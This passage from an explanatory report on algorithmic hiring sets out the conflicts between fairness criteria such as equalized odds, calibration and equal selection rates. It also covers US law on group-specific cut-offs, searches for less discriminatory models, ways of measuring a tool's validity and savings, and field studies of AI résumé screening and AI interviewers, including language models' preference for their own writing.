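| Equal true-positive rates | P(R = 1 given Y = 1 and G) | It misses more of our strong applicants | 80% | 80% |
| Equalized odds | The true-positive rate and the false-positive rate, P(R = 1 given Y = 0 and G) | It makes more mistakes about one group | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% |
| Calibration | P(Y = 1 given S = s and G), for every score s | The same score means different things | 80% and 20% | 63% and 10% |
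| Equal precision | P(Y = 1 given R = 1 and G) | A recommendation is less reliable for one group | 80% | 63% |

In the calibration row, "recommended" and "not recommended" count as the tool's only two scores. The tool satisfies equalized odds, and therefore has equal true-positive rates, but it fails the other three criteria.

Equal selection rates are the only criterion that takes no account of who would do the job well. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave two objections to it. An employer could meet the criterion by picking strong applicants from one group and weak ones from another, perhaps because it had little training data on the second group. The criterion can also rule out a perfect tool, which in the invented example would recommend 50% of group A and 30% of group B. But an employer can check selection rates without performance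 ratings. The other criteria all depend on Y, so they are only as accurate as the ratings. If managers had underrated group B in the way the previous section described, the tool would actually recommend 56% of that group's strong workers, not 80%.

Hardt and colleagues instead proposed equalized odds and a weaker condition, equal true-positive rates, which they called "equal opportunity". A perfectly accurate tool always meets both. They also argued that equalized odds gives employers a reason to collect better information. If a model is inaccurate for one group, equalized odds makes the employer's selections worse overall, whereas without it the inaccuracy would harm that group's strong applicants.

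*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) objects to the requirement in equalized odds that groups have equal false-positive rates. It uses pretrial detention to show that worse predictions can sometimes lower a group's false-positive rate. Judges then detain defendants because of bad luck rather than because they pose the greatest risk. A hiring tool could likewise meet the requirement by ignoring information that separates strong applicants from weak ones.

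Calibration matters most to a recruiter who acts on the score. If a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of a strong rating in one group and a 50% chance in another, the recruiter has a reason to treat applicants with the same score differently depending on their group. Calibration is also close to the standard industrial psychologists use, because testing specialists describe a calibrated test as free from predictive bias.

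A calibrated score can still have unequal precision across groups once an employer applies a cut-off. Suppose every applicant above the cut-off scores either 0.6 or 0.9, and both scores are accurate for both groups. If two-thirds of group A's recommended applicants score 0.9 but only one-third of group B's do, precision is 80% for group A and 70% for group B.

### Deriving the conflict

Let p be the share of a group's applicants who are strong, often called the *base rate*. Let TPR and FPR be the true-positive and false-positive rates, and let PPV, short for positive predictive value, be the precision. Among N applicants, the tool recommends N × p × TPR strong applicants and N × (1 − p) × FPR others. Dividing the others by the strong ones gives:

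(1 − PPV) / PPV = [(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × TPR]

This rearranges to:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this equation to show that the criteria conflict. If two groups have the same precision and the same true-positive rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. The equation follows from counting alone, so it applies to a recruiter's decisions as much as to a model's.

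For group A, the equation gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 20%, which matches the tool. Suppose a developer wants group B to have the same 80% precision and 80% true-positive rate. Group B's base rate is 0.30, so its false-positive rate must be 0.429 × 0.25 × 0.80, or 8.6%. The second row of the next table shows the result. In the third row, the employer instead equalizes selection rates by adding 48 people at random from the 248 group B applicants whom the tool had turned down:

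| Group B (120 strong, 280 others) | Strong recommended | Others recommended | Precision | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 96 | 56 | 63% | 38% | 0.76 |
| Same precision as group A | 96 | 24 | 80% | 30% | 0.60 |
| Same selection rate as group A | About 101 | About 99 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

Equal precision lowers the impact ratio from 0.76 to 0.60, even further below the four-fifths threshold. It also requires a more accurate tool, because just raising group B's cut-off would reject some of the 96 strong applicants along with the others. Equalizing selection rates by choosing extra applicants at random would bring in about 43 people whom managers would not rate strong and only about five whom they would. A tool with a finer score could choose better, but only 24 strong applicants remain to be found.

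No tool could give group B both a 50% selection rate and 80% precision. A 50% selection rate would mean recommending 200 people, but only 120 people in the group are strong, so precision could not exceed 60% even with perfect prediction.

Equal selection rates also conflict with equalized odds, which requires groups to have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate, the share of its applicants who are qualified. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different base rates, their selection rates can be equal only when TPR equals FPR. A tool that met this condition would recommend unqualified applicants at the same rate as qualified ones, so it would be useless for screening.

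### The proof for scores, and the exceptions

The conflict became well known through a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Reporters at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally precise for both groups. Chouldechova showed that the findings were connected. Because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants in the data reoffended, equal precision made some imbalance in the errors unavoidable.

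Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without assuming a cut-off. They considered three conditions. First, scores must be calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 70% of the applicants in each group who score 0.7 turn out to be strong. Second, strong applicants must have the same average score in every group. Third, applicants who are not strong must also have the same average score in every group.

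A short argument shows why these conditions conflict. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. If strong applicants average x in both groups and the others average y in both, then:

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, so p × (1 − x) = (1 − p) × y

When x is below 1, only one value of p satisfies this equation, so the groups must have the same base rate. Otherwise, x is 1 and y is 0, which means the scores predict perfectly.

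All three conditions can therefore be met only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. Equal base rates make this possible but don't guarantee it, since a model can still be less accurate for one group. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three only if it is close to one of these two cases. They did not recommend any condition over the others.

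*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) points out one more exception that Chouldechova's equation allows. If a tool never recommends a weak applicant, precision is 100% and the false-positive rate is zero in every group, whatever the base rates. If it also misses the same share of strong applicants in each group, it satisfies both equal precision and equalized odds. Few employers could predict performance well enough to use this exception.

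In hiring, the recorded base rates may be wrong. If half of each group were actually strong, as in the earlier example of managers who underrated group B, a better tool could meet every criterion.

### Separate cut-offs and the 1991 ban

Developers can try to meet a criterion by changing the data before training, changing the training itself, or changing how the employer uses the scores afterward. Hardt and colleagues worked out the third approach, in which the employer keeps the model and sets a different cut-off for each group. Meeting equalized odds may also require some randomness, in which case two people from the same group with the same score can get different results.

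*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives figures for a calibrated score and two groups with the base rates from the invented example, 50% for group A and 30% for group B. With a cut-off of 0.50 for everyone, precision is similar, at 73.1% for group A and 68.5% for group B. But 52.6% of strong members of group B fall below the cut-off, compared with 28.2% in group A. Lowering group B's cut-off to 0.30 reduces its share to 26.6% and makes the false-positive rates, previously 26.7% for group A and 9.3% for group B, almost equal.

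In a hiring tool, this change would raise the impact ratio from about 0.42 to 0.83. It would also lower group B's precision to about 54%. Applicants from group A who scored between 0.30 and 0.50 could object that the employer rejected them while advancing group B applicants with the same scores.

Under US law, an employer may not adjust applicants' scores on job tests, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results" because of membership in any group that Title VII protects (U.S. Code, *Unlawful employment practices*, 1995). Congress introduced this ban in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. For years the Department of Labor had supported the use of a general aptitude test whose scores employment services adjusted by comparing applicants with others of their own racial or ethnic group, a practice critics called "race norming". A committee of the National Academies had recommended that some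 form of score adjustment continue.

Courts have applied the ban to separate cut-offs. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) cites *Dean v. City of Shreveport* (2006), in which a federal appeals court ruled against a city that had separated civil service exam scores by race and sex. Treating applicants differently by group could still be disparate treatment even if, as an employer might argue, a model's reading of a résumé is not a "test".

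The same legal problem affects many methods that change the data. One method rescales each feature separately for men and women so that both groups have the same average, which means the program must know a new applicant's gender to score them. Rottman, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data*, conclude that US employers should not use such methods, and add that most of the data-changing methods from machine learning researchers are of this kind.

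### What happens when a model must infer the group

Developers can try to stay within the law by using group membership only during training. The program penalizes a model whose selections fall below a required impact ratio, but the finished model scores new applicants without using their race as an input. *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which also reports the oversampling experiment described earlier, examines how these methods affect predictive bias.

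They proved that, for a given selection rate and required impact ratio, the best possible model ranks applicants by:

score = expected performance + λ × P(applicant belongs to the minority group)

The model estimates both parts from the applicant's features. λ is zero if the unadjusted model already meets the required ratio, and otherwise it is large enough to meet that ratio.

Suppose one applicant has an expected rating of 3.4 and, judging by the features, a 20% chance of belonging to the minority group. Another has an expected rating of 3.3 and an 80% chance. If λ is 0.5, their scores are 3.5 and 3.7, so the second applicant moves ahead. But the first applicant may belong to the minority group, in which case an adjustment meant to help the group would have moved that person down.

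The added term is larger on average for minority applicants, so the score tends to over-predict their performance. This can happen even when none of the features the model uses has predictive bias.

Zhang and colleagues checked the result in 4,320 simulations of hiring with five common measures, including a cognitive ability test and a structured interview. They varied the selection rate, the required ratio, the amount of training data and the size of the group differences. Using Cleary's test, they found significant predictive bias in 89.6% of the simulations. The bias was usually a difference in intercepts and was greatest when employers selected few people and required equal selection rates.

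In one set of simulations, raising the required impact ratio from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered the correlation between scores and performance from 0.48 to 0.37. At ratios of 0.7 and above, the adjusted model rejected more than 20% of the minority applicants whom the unadjusted model would have selected. The minority group as a whole still gained, since a higher ratio means a higher selection rate relative to the majority.

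The researchers also tested data from a Fortune 500 company's entry-level hiring tests, where the groups' average performance differed by only 0.11 standard deviations. Predictive bias remained but was smaller.

The article's abstract calls predictive bias "a mathematical certainty", which is a little too strong. The theorem has exceptions when the unadjusted model already meets the required ratio or when the features contain no information about group membership. The theorem also describes an ideal model with plenty of data. More importantly, the researchers measured predictive bias against recorded performance. If managers had underrated the minority group, an adjustment could appear to over-predict that group's performance while making the scores more accurate.

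### Diversity and validity

The assessments that best predict performance often have the largest differences between groups. Industrial psychologists called this problem the *diversity–validity dilemma* long before employers used machine learning. Cognitive ability tests are the usual example. In *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, Gottfredson argued that valid, unbiased selection often guarantees disparate impact as long as large racial gaps in job-related skills persist. On that view, employers can often avoid disparate impact only through unlawful racial preferences.

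Employers can sometimes ease this trade-off by giving less weight to a test with large group differences and more to an interview with smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues' article cites research by Wee and colleagues in which choosing weights this way could as much as double the share of minority hires with no loss of expected performance. A gain of that size depends on having other good predictors and on starting from weights that can be improved.

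Rottman and colleagues, who all worked for the vendor Hirevue, claim that machine learning can also ease the conflict. They tested two methods on recorded video interviews from real applicants. The first repeatedly removes features that increase group differences and reduce validity. They give the phrase "my husband" as an example of a misleading feature. If managers rate men lower than women, the phrase can raise an applicant's score because it suggests that she is a woman, even if it has nothing to do with her work.

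The second method adds a penalty for group differences to the model's training objective. In simplified form, training minimizes:

prediction error + λ × difference between groups' scores

Both methods reduced group differences while maintaining validity, and the penalty worked better than removing features. The evidence is useful because it comes from actual interviews, but HireVue had a commercial interest in the result. The penalty is also the kind of adjustment that Zhang and colleagues criticize. One of Zhang's co-authors worked for another vendor, Modern Hire, so the disagreement is not simply between vendors and academics.

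Both findings can be true because validity is a correlation across all applicants, and a model can keep nearly the same correlation while over-predicting one group and under-predicting another. To answer Zhang and colleagues, a vendor would need to run Cleary's test on the adjusted scores. Penalties also reduce validity more as λ grows, so a vendor that modestly reduces group differences with little loss of validity has not shown that it could eliminate them with so little loss.

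### Choosing among equally accurate models

Developers usually train many models before choosing one. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that several of these models will often be equally accurate but make different mistakes, and so have different selection rates. A developer can compare their impact ratios and choose the model with the smallest gap between groups.

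The invented tool is right about 800 of its 1,000 applicants. Suppose the developer finds another model that recommends 230 strong applicants and 50 others from group A, and 104 strong applicants and 64 others from group B:

| | Original tool | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 800 | 800 |
| Selection rates, A and B | 50% and 38% | 47% and 42% |
| Impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| True-positive rates, A and B | 80% and 80% | 77% and 87% |
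| Precision, A and B | 80% and 63% | 82% and 62% |

The alternative passes the four-fifths rule without any loss of accuracy, but it no longer has equalized odds.

This approach may escape the 1991 ban because the employer applies one model and one cut-off to everyone. Black and colleagues argue that a developer who considers race when comparing models does not base a decision about any individual on that person's race. They concede that training a model to equalize selection rates may raise legal concerns, which would make penalties like Hirevue's legally less certain. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, a law review article by Kim, one of Black's co-authors, similarly argues that considering race to reduce bias is not always discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel takes a much stricter view, described earlier, under which the purpose of changing the racial balance could itself make the choice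 unlawful.

The search works only if the original model can be improved. Zhang and colleagues' theorem is about a model that already makes the best possible use of its features, so reducing its group differences must make it perform worse. Real models often don't use their features that well. But Black and colleagues acknowledge that if a model makes few errors, a developer has few to redistribute, and a large gap in selection rates may remain.

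An alternative model can also look promising by chance. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that, provided no two applicants are identical, some rule can always achieve perfect accuracy on one set of past applicants and equal selection rates on another. Such a rule could memorize the right answer for each person, which would not help with new applicants. Developers therefore need to test alternative models on data they did not use to build or choose them.

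Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding a less discriminatory model is computationally intractable in the worst case, but they expect this to matter little in practice. When they generated alternative models at random, some had smaller gaps on new data, sometimes with no loss of accuracy.

The best-documented search for models with smaller gaps between groups comes from lending. Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers, let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for White applicants. It then tried different combinations of features and training settings and found several models with smaller gaps. It counted a model as equally good if its performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around the original's.

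Upstart rejected that standard, saying the alternative would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models". The work took almost two years, and Upstart replaced its original model before the monitor could recommend an alternative. Black and colleagues conclude that companies should have to search for alternatives while developing a model, since rejected applicants rarely have the data or money to do so themselves.

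Such a duty would need a stopping point, because another round of training might always produce a model with a slightly smaller gap. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes that a company stop when the expected reduction in disparate impact from training more models is too small to justify the effort, though someone still has to decide how large a reduction would justify it.

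## Validity and efficiency: whether the tools pick good workers

A developer can equalize selection rates or errors between groups without learning whether the people a tool recommends do the job well. An employer considering a tool also needs to know whether its scores predict job performance, whether they predict it better than the employer's own recruiters do, and whether the tool saves time or money. A fast, cheap tool may produce scores that predict nothing, and even accurate scores may add little if recruiters already choose well.

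### A lottery would pass a bias audit

Suppose the employer with 1,000 applicants replaced its invented tool with a lottery that picked 452 people, the same number the tool recommends. The table shows the lottery's average results:

| | Invented tool | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates, A and B | 50% and 38% | 45% and 45% |
| Impact ratio | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| True-positive rates, A and B | 80% and 80% | 45% and 45% |
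| False-positive rates, A and B | 20% and 20% | 45% and 45% |
| Share of those selected who would be rated strong | 74% | 42% |

The lottery passes the four-fifths rule, which the tool fails. A single draw would fail it by chance less than 1% of the time. The lottery also meets equalized odds and would show no average gap in a paired-résumé test. But only 42% of the people it selects would earn a strong rating, the same share as in the whole pool, so it does not help find better workers.

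The lottery would fail some of the other tests, such as equal precision, because half of the people it selected from group A would be strong, compared with 30% of those from group B. But an audit that reports only selection rates by group could not distinguish it from an excellent tool with equal selection rates.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* tested whether eight AI platforms could tell qualified, mismatched and unqualified résumés apart. Some models that had appeared unbiased could not properly evaluate the résumés and relied on matching keywords. The study calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality". It used the platforms' free versions. Paid versions might do better, but an employer would have to test them for competence separately from bias to know.

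### What validity is worth

Psychologists usually express validity as the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance. A lottery would have a validity of 0, and a perfect predictor would have a validity of 1. If a recommendation counts as a score of 1 and a rejection as 0, the invented tool's validity is about 0.60, which is unrealistically high. The US government aptitude test discussed earlier had a validity of about 0.15.

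A standard formula converts validity into money:

gain per hire per year = r × z̄ × SD

Here r is the validity, z̄ is the average score of the people hired, in standard deviations above the average applicant, and SD is the dollar value of one standard deviation of job performance. If scores follow a normal distribution and the employer hires the top 20%, z̄ is 1.40. Suppose a worker who performs one standard deviation above average is worth $20,000 a year more than an average worker. With a tool whose validity is 0.30, the employer gains 0.30 × 1.40 × $20,000, or $8,400 per hire per year. With a validity of 0.10, the gain is $2,800.

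The gain also depends on how selective the employer can be:

| Share of applicants hired | Average standardized score (z̄) | Gain at validity 0.10 | Gain at validity 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | $1,600 | $4,800 |
| Top 20% | 1.40 | $2,800 | $8,400 |
| Top 5% | 2.06 | $4,100 | $12,400 |

These figures compare the tool with hiring at random from the same applicants. If an employer's recruiters already achieve a validity of 0.20, replacing them with a tool at 0.30 gains only $2,800 per hire when the employer hires the top 20%, before subtracting the tool's cost. The formula also assumes that the chosen applicants accept their offers and that performance rises steadily with the score. By the same arithmetic, the drop in validity from 0.48 to 0.37 that came with reducing group differences in the simulations described earlier would cost about $3,100 per hire.

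Employers can rarely measure a tool's validity well from their own records. If an employer hires only the top 20% on a tool with a validity of 0.30, the people it hires have similar scores, and the correlation between their scores and their performance falls to about 0.15. Supervisors' ratings of performance are also unreliable, and with the reliability of 0.52 mentioned earlier, the employer would see a correlation of only about 0.10. Among 50 employees, chance could easily produce a correlation of that size. A weak result in one company's records is therefore poor evidence that a tool doesn't work.

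Vendors could combine data from many employers, but they publish little. *Scientific, Legal, and Ethical Concerns About AI-Based Personnel Selection Tools* (Tippins, Oswald and McPhail, 2021) argues that many AI assessments come with almost no documentation of how developers built them or whether they improve on conventional tests. Vendors often claim higher validity and smaller group differences, but the evidence is frequently unavailable. All three researchers are industrial psychologists, whose profession also develops conventional tests, so they have some stake in the comparison.

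### Managers who overrule a test

Some of the best evidence on whether testing improves hiring predates language models. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-center work. The test included questions about personality, technical skills and how applicants would handle situations at work. Its vendor used past workers' performance to decide which answers mattered. The test rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers saw the color but could hire whomever they liked.

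The firms' locations adopted the test at different times, which let the researchers compare people hired with and without it, using records of nearly 266,000 hires. Their main measure of a good hire was length of employment, because turnover was a serious problem in these jobs. The median worker stayed only 99 days, including weeks of paid training. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* found that testing increased length of employment by about 15%. Among workers who had already left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red.

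Hoffman and colleagues then looked at exceptions, such as a manager hiring a yellow applicant while a green applicant went unhired. Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have hired better workers. The result suggests that managers often overruled the test because of mistakes or personal preferences.

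The evidence on exceptions is weaker than the evidence on testing itself. Managers chose when to make exceptions, and the records do not show job offers. If a green applicant turned down a job and the manager then hired a yellow one, that hire would wrongly appear as an exception in the data.

The test also did not clearly predict how fast people worked. The researchers had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the hired workers, and it was similar for all three colors. Managers may have hired red applicants only when they had other strengths, which would hide a difference. The available evidence supports using this test to reduce turnover, but gives an employer little reason to expect higher output per hour.

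### Résumé algorithms and recruiters

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) compared recruiters with an algorithm in a field experiment. A large company had trained the algorithm to predict which applicants for software engineering jobs would pass interviews. In randomly selected cases, the algorithm overrode the recruiters' decisions. The interviewers did not know how a candidate had reached them.

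Candidates whom only the algorithm would have chosen were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer than those the recruiters would also have chosen. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer and, once hired, were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. If one standard deviation is worth $20,000 a year, that is $4,000 to $8,000 a year. The gains came from less traditional candidates, including people without elite degrees, referrals or previous experience.

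It may seem surprising that an algorithm trained on recruiters' decisions could correct their bias. Cowgill's explanation is that the recruiters were inconsistent. In a simplified version of his model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses between a traditional candidate and a nontraditional one, and the records count anyone not interviewed as unsuccessful. Suppose 60% of the nontraditional candidates would pass an interview, compared with 30% of the traditional ones:

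| How often the recruiter picks the nontraditional candidate | Recorded success rate, nontraditional | Recorded success rate, traditional | Algorithm favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 × 0.60 = 24% | 0.60 × 0.30 = 18% | Nontraditional |
| 20% | 0.20 × 0.60 = 12% | 0.80 × 0.30 = 24% | Traditional |

In both rows, the recruiter is biased against the better candidates. In the first row, the recruiter still gives them enough chances for the algorithm to learn that they do well. When they get fewer chances, the algorithm copies the bias.

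The model also shows that an algorithm's weights can be misleading, because an algorithm may penalize inexperience and still help inexperienced applicants if recruiters penalize it more. However, Cowgill studied one job in one location, at a company that wanted to hire as many qualified engineers as it could. The results may not apply to an employer choosing five people from 500.

An employer can also gather the missing information deliberately. *Hiring as Exploration* used past applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 firm. The researchers built a conventional algorithm that picked applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. They built another that gave extra credit when the prediction was uncertain. In simplified form:

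exploration score = predicted chance + bonus × uncertainty

Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 0.20 with an uncertainty of 0.02. Another has a predicted chance of 0.15 with an uncertainty of 0.10, because the firm has interviewed few people with a similar background. With a bonus of 1, their scores are 0.22 and 0.25, so the second applicant gets the interview. The result then improves the algorithm's predictions about similar people. The researchers estimated the following results:

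| Who chose the interviewees | Share of interviewees hired | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Conventional algorithm | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

Both algorithms chose people who were much more likely to be hired, but only the exploring one selected more Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews. It did so even when the researchers withheld race, ethnicity and gender from it.

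Because this was not a live trial, the researchers had to estimate how people the firm never interviewed would have done, using interviewed applicants with similar résumés. These estimates would be misleading if recruiters had spotted good applicants in ways the data did not capture. The firm had assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so the researchers could check this by comparing the applicants chosen by strict and lenient recruiters. Those chosen by strict recruiters did no better at interview, which suggests that recruiters had little insight beyond what was in the data.

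Being hired also doesn't show that someone works well, and the algorithms had an advantage on hiring because they were trained to predict who would be hired. The firm had performance ratings and promotion records for only a small group of employees. In that group, the algorithms' scores correlated more positively with both measures than the scores of a model trained to imitate recruiters.

### AI interviewers

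*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), the field experiment with 67,056 applicants mentioned earlier, tested whether AI can conduct an interview, not whether it can judge one. Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Their main comparison covers the 53,660 applications that, according to Zhao and Wei, went directly to an AI or human interviewer. AI and human interviewers followed the same guide.

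Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73% of applicants in the AI group and 8.70% of those in the human group, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. Among people who accepted offers, those from the AI group were 6% more likely to still be employed after a month, which suggests that the higher offer rate did not simply reflect lower standards. In the revised *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), Jabarian and Henkel add that the hired workers' productivity did not decline.

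The AI interviews tended to cover more of the required topics, but the software had technical difficulties in 7% of them, and 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI. Recruiters gave AI-led interviews less weight than their own and relied more on a separate language test. The recruitment firm supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the firm.

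*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested AI interviews that also rated each applicant's skills. Two of its four authors are affiliated with micro1, which makes the software, so it is partly a vendor study. In one experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed an AI interview. Some recruiters saw the résumé and the interview report, while others saw only the résumé and its automated score. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which recruiters had chosen them. Of the candidates chosen with the report, 46% passed this interview, compared with 29% of the others.

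The difference is promising but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 34 percentage points. A second experiment, with 34,493 applications for a junior engineering job, found a 20-point difference, but the confidence interval includes zero. Part of the benefit may come from checking claims on résumés. In the second experiment, about 21% of applicants who completed the interview had listed a required skill that the AI found no sign of. An expert who reviewed 60 recordings agreed with 96.1% of the AI's judgments about whether applicants had shown a skill.

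Passing another interview is an indirect measure of quality, and Aka and colleagues had no data on job performance. They think AI interviews help most for junior technical jobs, so the gains for other jobs are probably smaller.

### Savings and who pays for them

The potential savings are easiest to see in résumé screening. Tippins and colleagues describe an employer that received 500,000 résumés a year for its sales jobs. At one minute each, reading them would take more than 1,000 working days. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025), a study by the vendor Eightfold, estimated that GPT-4o cost about $10.50 to score 1,000 résumés. At that price, scoring all 500,000 would cost $5,250. These savings are not evidence of validity, since choosing applicants at random would cost even less.

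Saving time at one step can also cause delays at the next. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, the AI interviewed applicants sooner, but recruiters then took longer to decide, perhaps because they had not met the applicants. Among remote applicants who eventually started work, recruiters took a median of 6.7 days to decide after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one. The whole process took a median of 22 days with AI and 19 without, although a difference that large could be due to chance.

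Whether the AI interviewer saved money depended on local wages. Jabarian and Henkel calculated how many interviews an employer would need before the savings covered the setup cost:

break-even number = setup cost / (cost of a human interview − cost of an AI interview)

They assumed a setup cost of $10,000. At Philippine wages, they put the cost of a human interview at $2.48. If an AI interview cost $1.30, the employer would break even after 8,475 interviews. If it cost $3.03, the employer would lose money on every interview. In a high-wage country, where they put a human interview at $6.37, the employer would break even on the $1.30 AI interview after 1,972 interviews. These figures are adjusted estimates, not the firm's actual accounts.

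Some of the burden shifts to applicants. The interviews that Aka and colleagues studied took 30 to 40 minutes, so the 1,108 people who completed one in the first experiment spent between 550 and 740 hours on them. About three-quarters of the people invited did not finish. Aka and colleagues also cite *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment with roughly 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs. Requiring a recorded interview that an AI would evaluate reduced the number who continued by about 53%, with the losses concentrated among women and the most qualified applicants. An employer can lose more from these departures than it gains from a more valid score, and the gain formula omits this loss because it assumes a fixed pool of applicants.

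### Scores that change for irrelevant reasons

Some failures, such as inconsistent scoring, can affect anyone, so comparing groups may not reveal them. A score's validity cannot exceed the square root of its reliability (how closely repeated scores for the same people agree). If scores from two runs correlate at 0.50, validity cannot be higher than 0.71, even if a consistent version of the tool would predict performance perfectly.

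In 2022, Rhea and colleagues tested two products, Humantic AI and Crystal, that predicted applicants' personalities from text such as résumés. Crystal often scored the same résumé differently as a PDF and as plain text. An employer could have found this problem without data on race, gender or job performance.

Newer systems can be inconsistent too. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) compared screening by a single request to a language model with screening by an exchange between two AI agents, one acting for the candidate and one for the employer. Even when the two methods passed similar numbers of applications, they did not pass the same ones, so an applicant's result could depend on the method used. Some selections also changed when the researchers ran the same method again. The résumés were artificial, and the study could not establish which method made better decisions.

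Language models can also favor applicants who use the right writing software. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common. They had nine models write a new opening summary for each résumé based on its other sections. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original, without seeing those other sections.

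After controlling for features such as length, tone and word choice, the researchers found that the larger models strongly preferred their own versions, with scores from 67% to 82%. Each score is the share of choices for the model's own version minus the share for the human version, so 82% means the model chose its own about 91% of the time. The Robert H. Smith School of Business's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (2026) calls these scores "self-preference rates", which could suggest that a model chose its own version at most 82% of the time.

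Three of the models kept choosing their own summaries even when human judges thought the original was better, so better writing does not fully explain the result. Part of the preference may be for machine-written text in general, because GPT-4o also preferred summaries by another model, DeepSeek-V3, to its own.

Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Five human-written résumés competed against versions of the same résumés, with summaries written by the screening model, for four interview places. The researchers report that the versions with model-written summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, but their chart plots the difference between the two groups' percentages. If these are shares of the shortlist, a 60-point difference means the model's versions took 80% of the places, four times as many as the human-written ones.

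These models are old, and newer ones may have a weaker preference. But if many employers used the same model, an applicant who wrote without AI could be at a disadvantage with all of them, much like the people whom pymetrics' models repeatedly rejected.

Telling the models to ignore who wrote the text reduced GPT-4o's self-preference from 82% to 61% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 79% to 30%. Adding the votes of two small models worked better overall, reducing self-preference to 23–30% in the three models tested. The reduction doesn't show that the panel chose better candidates, because the small models had little preference between the versions, and nearly random votes would also have reduced self-preference.

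### Tests of competence in language models

Roy and colleagues tested whether language models can recognize stronger applicants. They built 210 résumés with known qualifications for 14 jobs, and fifteen experts reviewed the job descriptions and checked which versions of the résumés should rank higher. Four models then judged the résumés in six formats, including pass-or-fail decisions, numerical scores and comparisons.

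Numerical scores generally separated stronger résumés from weaker ones better than pass-or-fail decisions did. A pass-or-fail decision gives two qualified applicants the same result, even if one is much better qualified. Direct comparisons avoid that problem, but their results depended on which résumé came first, as described earlier. The same model can therefore be more or less useful depending on whether an employer asks it for a score, a pass-or-fail decision or a comparison.

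Recognizing qualifications on a résumé is only part of predicting performance. A model could rank all 210 résumés correctly by qualifications and still have low validity if those qualifications have little to do with how well people work.

Anzenberg and colleagues compared Eightfold's own model, Match Score, with language models from five companies on about 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs from real applications. Match Score ranked a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one 85% of the time (an AUROC of 0.85), compared with 77% for the best language models. Match Score also had smaller racial gaps in selection rates.

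The comparison favored the vendor's product in at least one way, because Eightfold had trained Match Score on hiring data while the language models received only instructions. More importantly, "successful" meant that a candidate had reached a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or a hire, so the test measured agreement with employers' decisions. If recruiters had seen the Match Score before making those decisions, they may have followed it, which could explain some of the agreement. To measure validity, Eightfold would need to compare the scores with how well candidates worked once hired.

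## The dispute over the word "bias"

Two people can agree on a tool's selection rates, its paired-résumé results and its validity, and still disagree about whether it is biased. Many psychologists and some vendors think critics apply the word to gaps that involve no error. Other researchers think the word draws attention away from tools that don't work at all, or is too vague to describe what happens to rejected applicants. The US government has also argued that efforts to prevent bias can make a model's output false.

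### Whether a gap is an error

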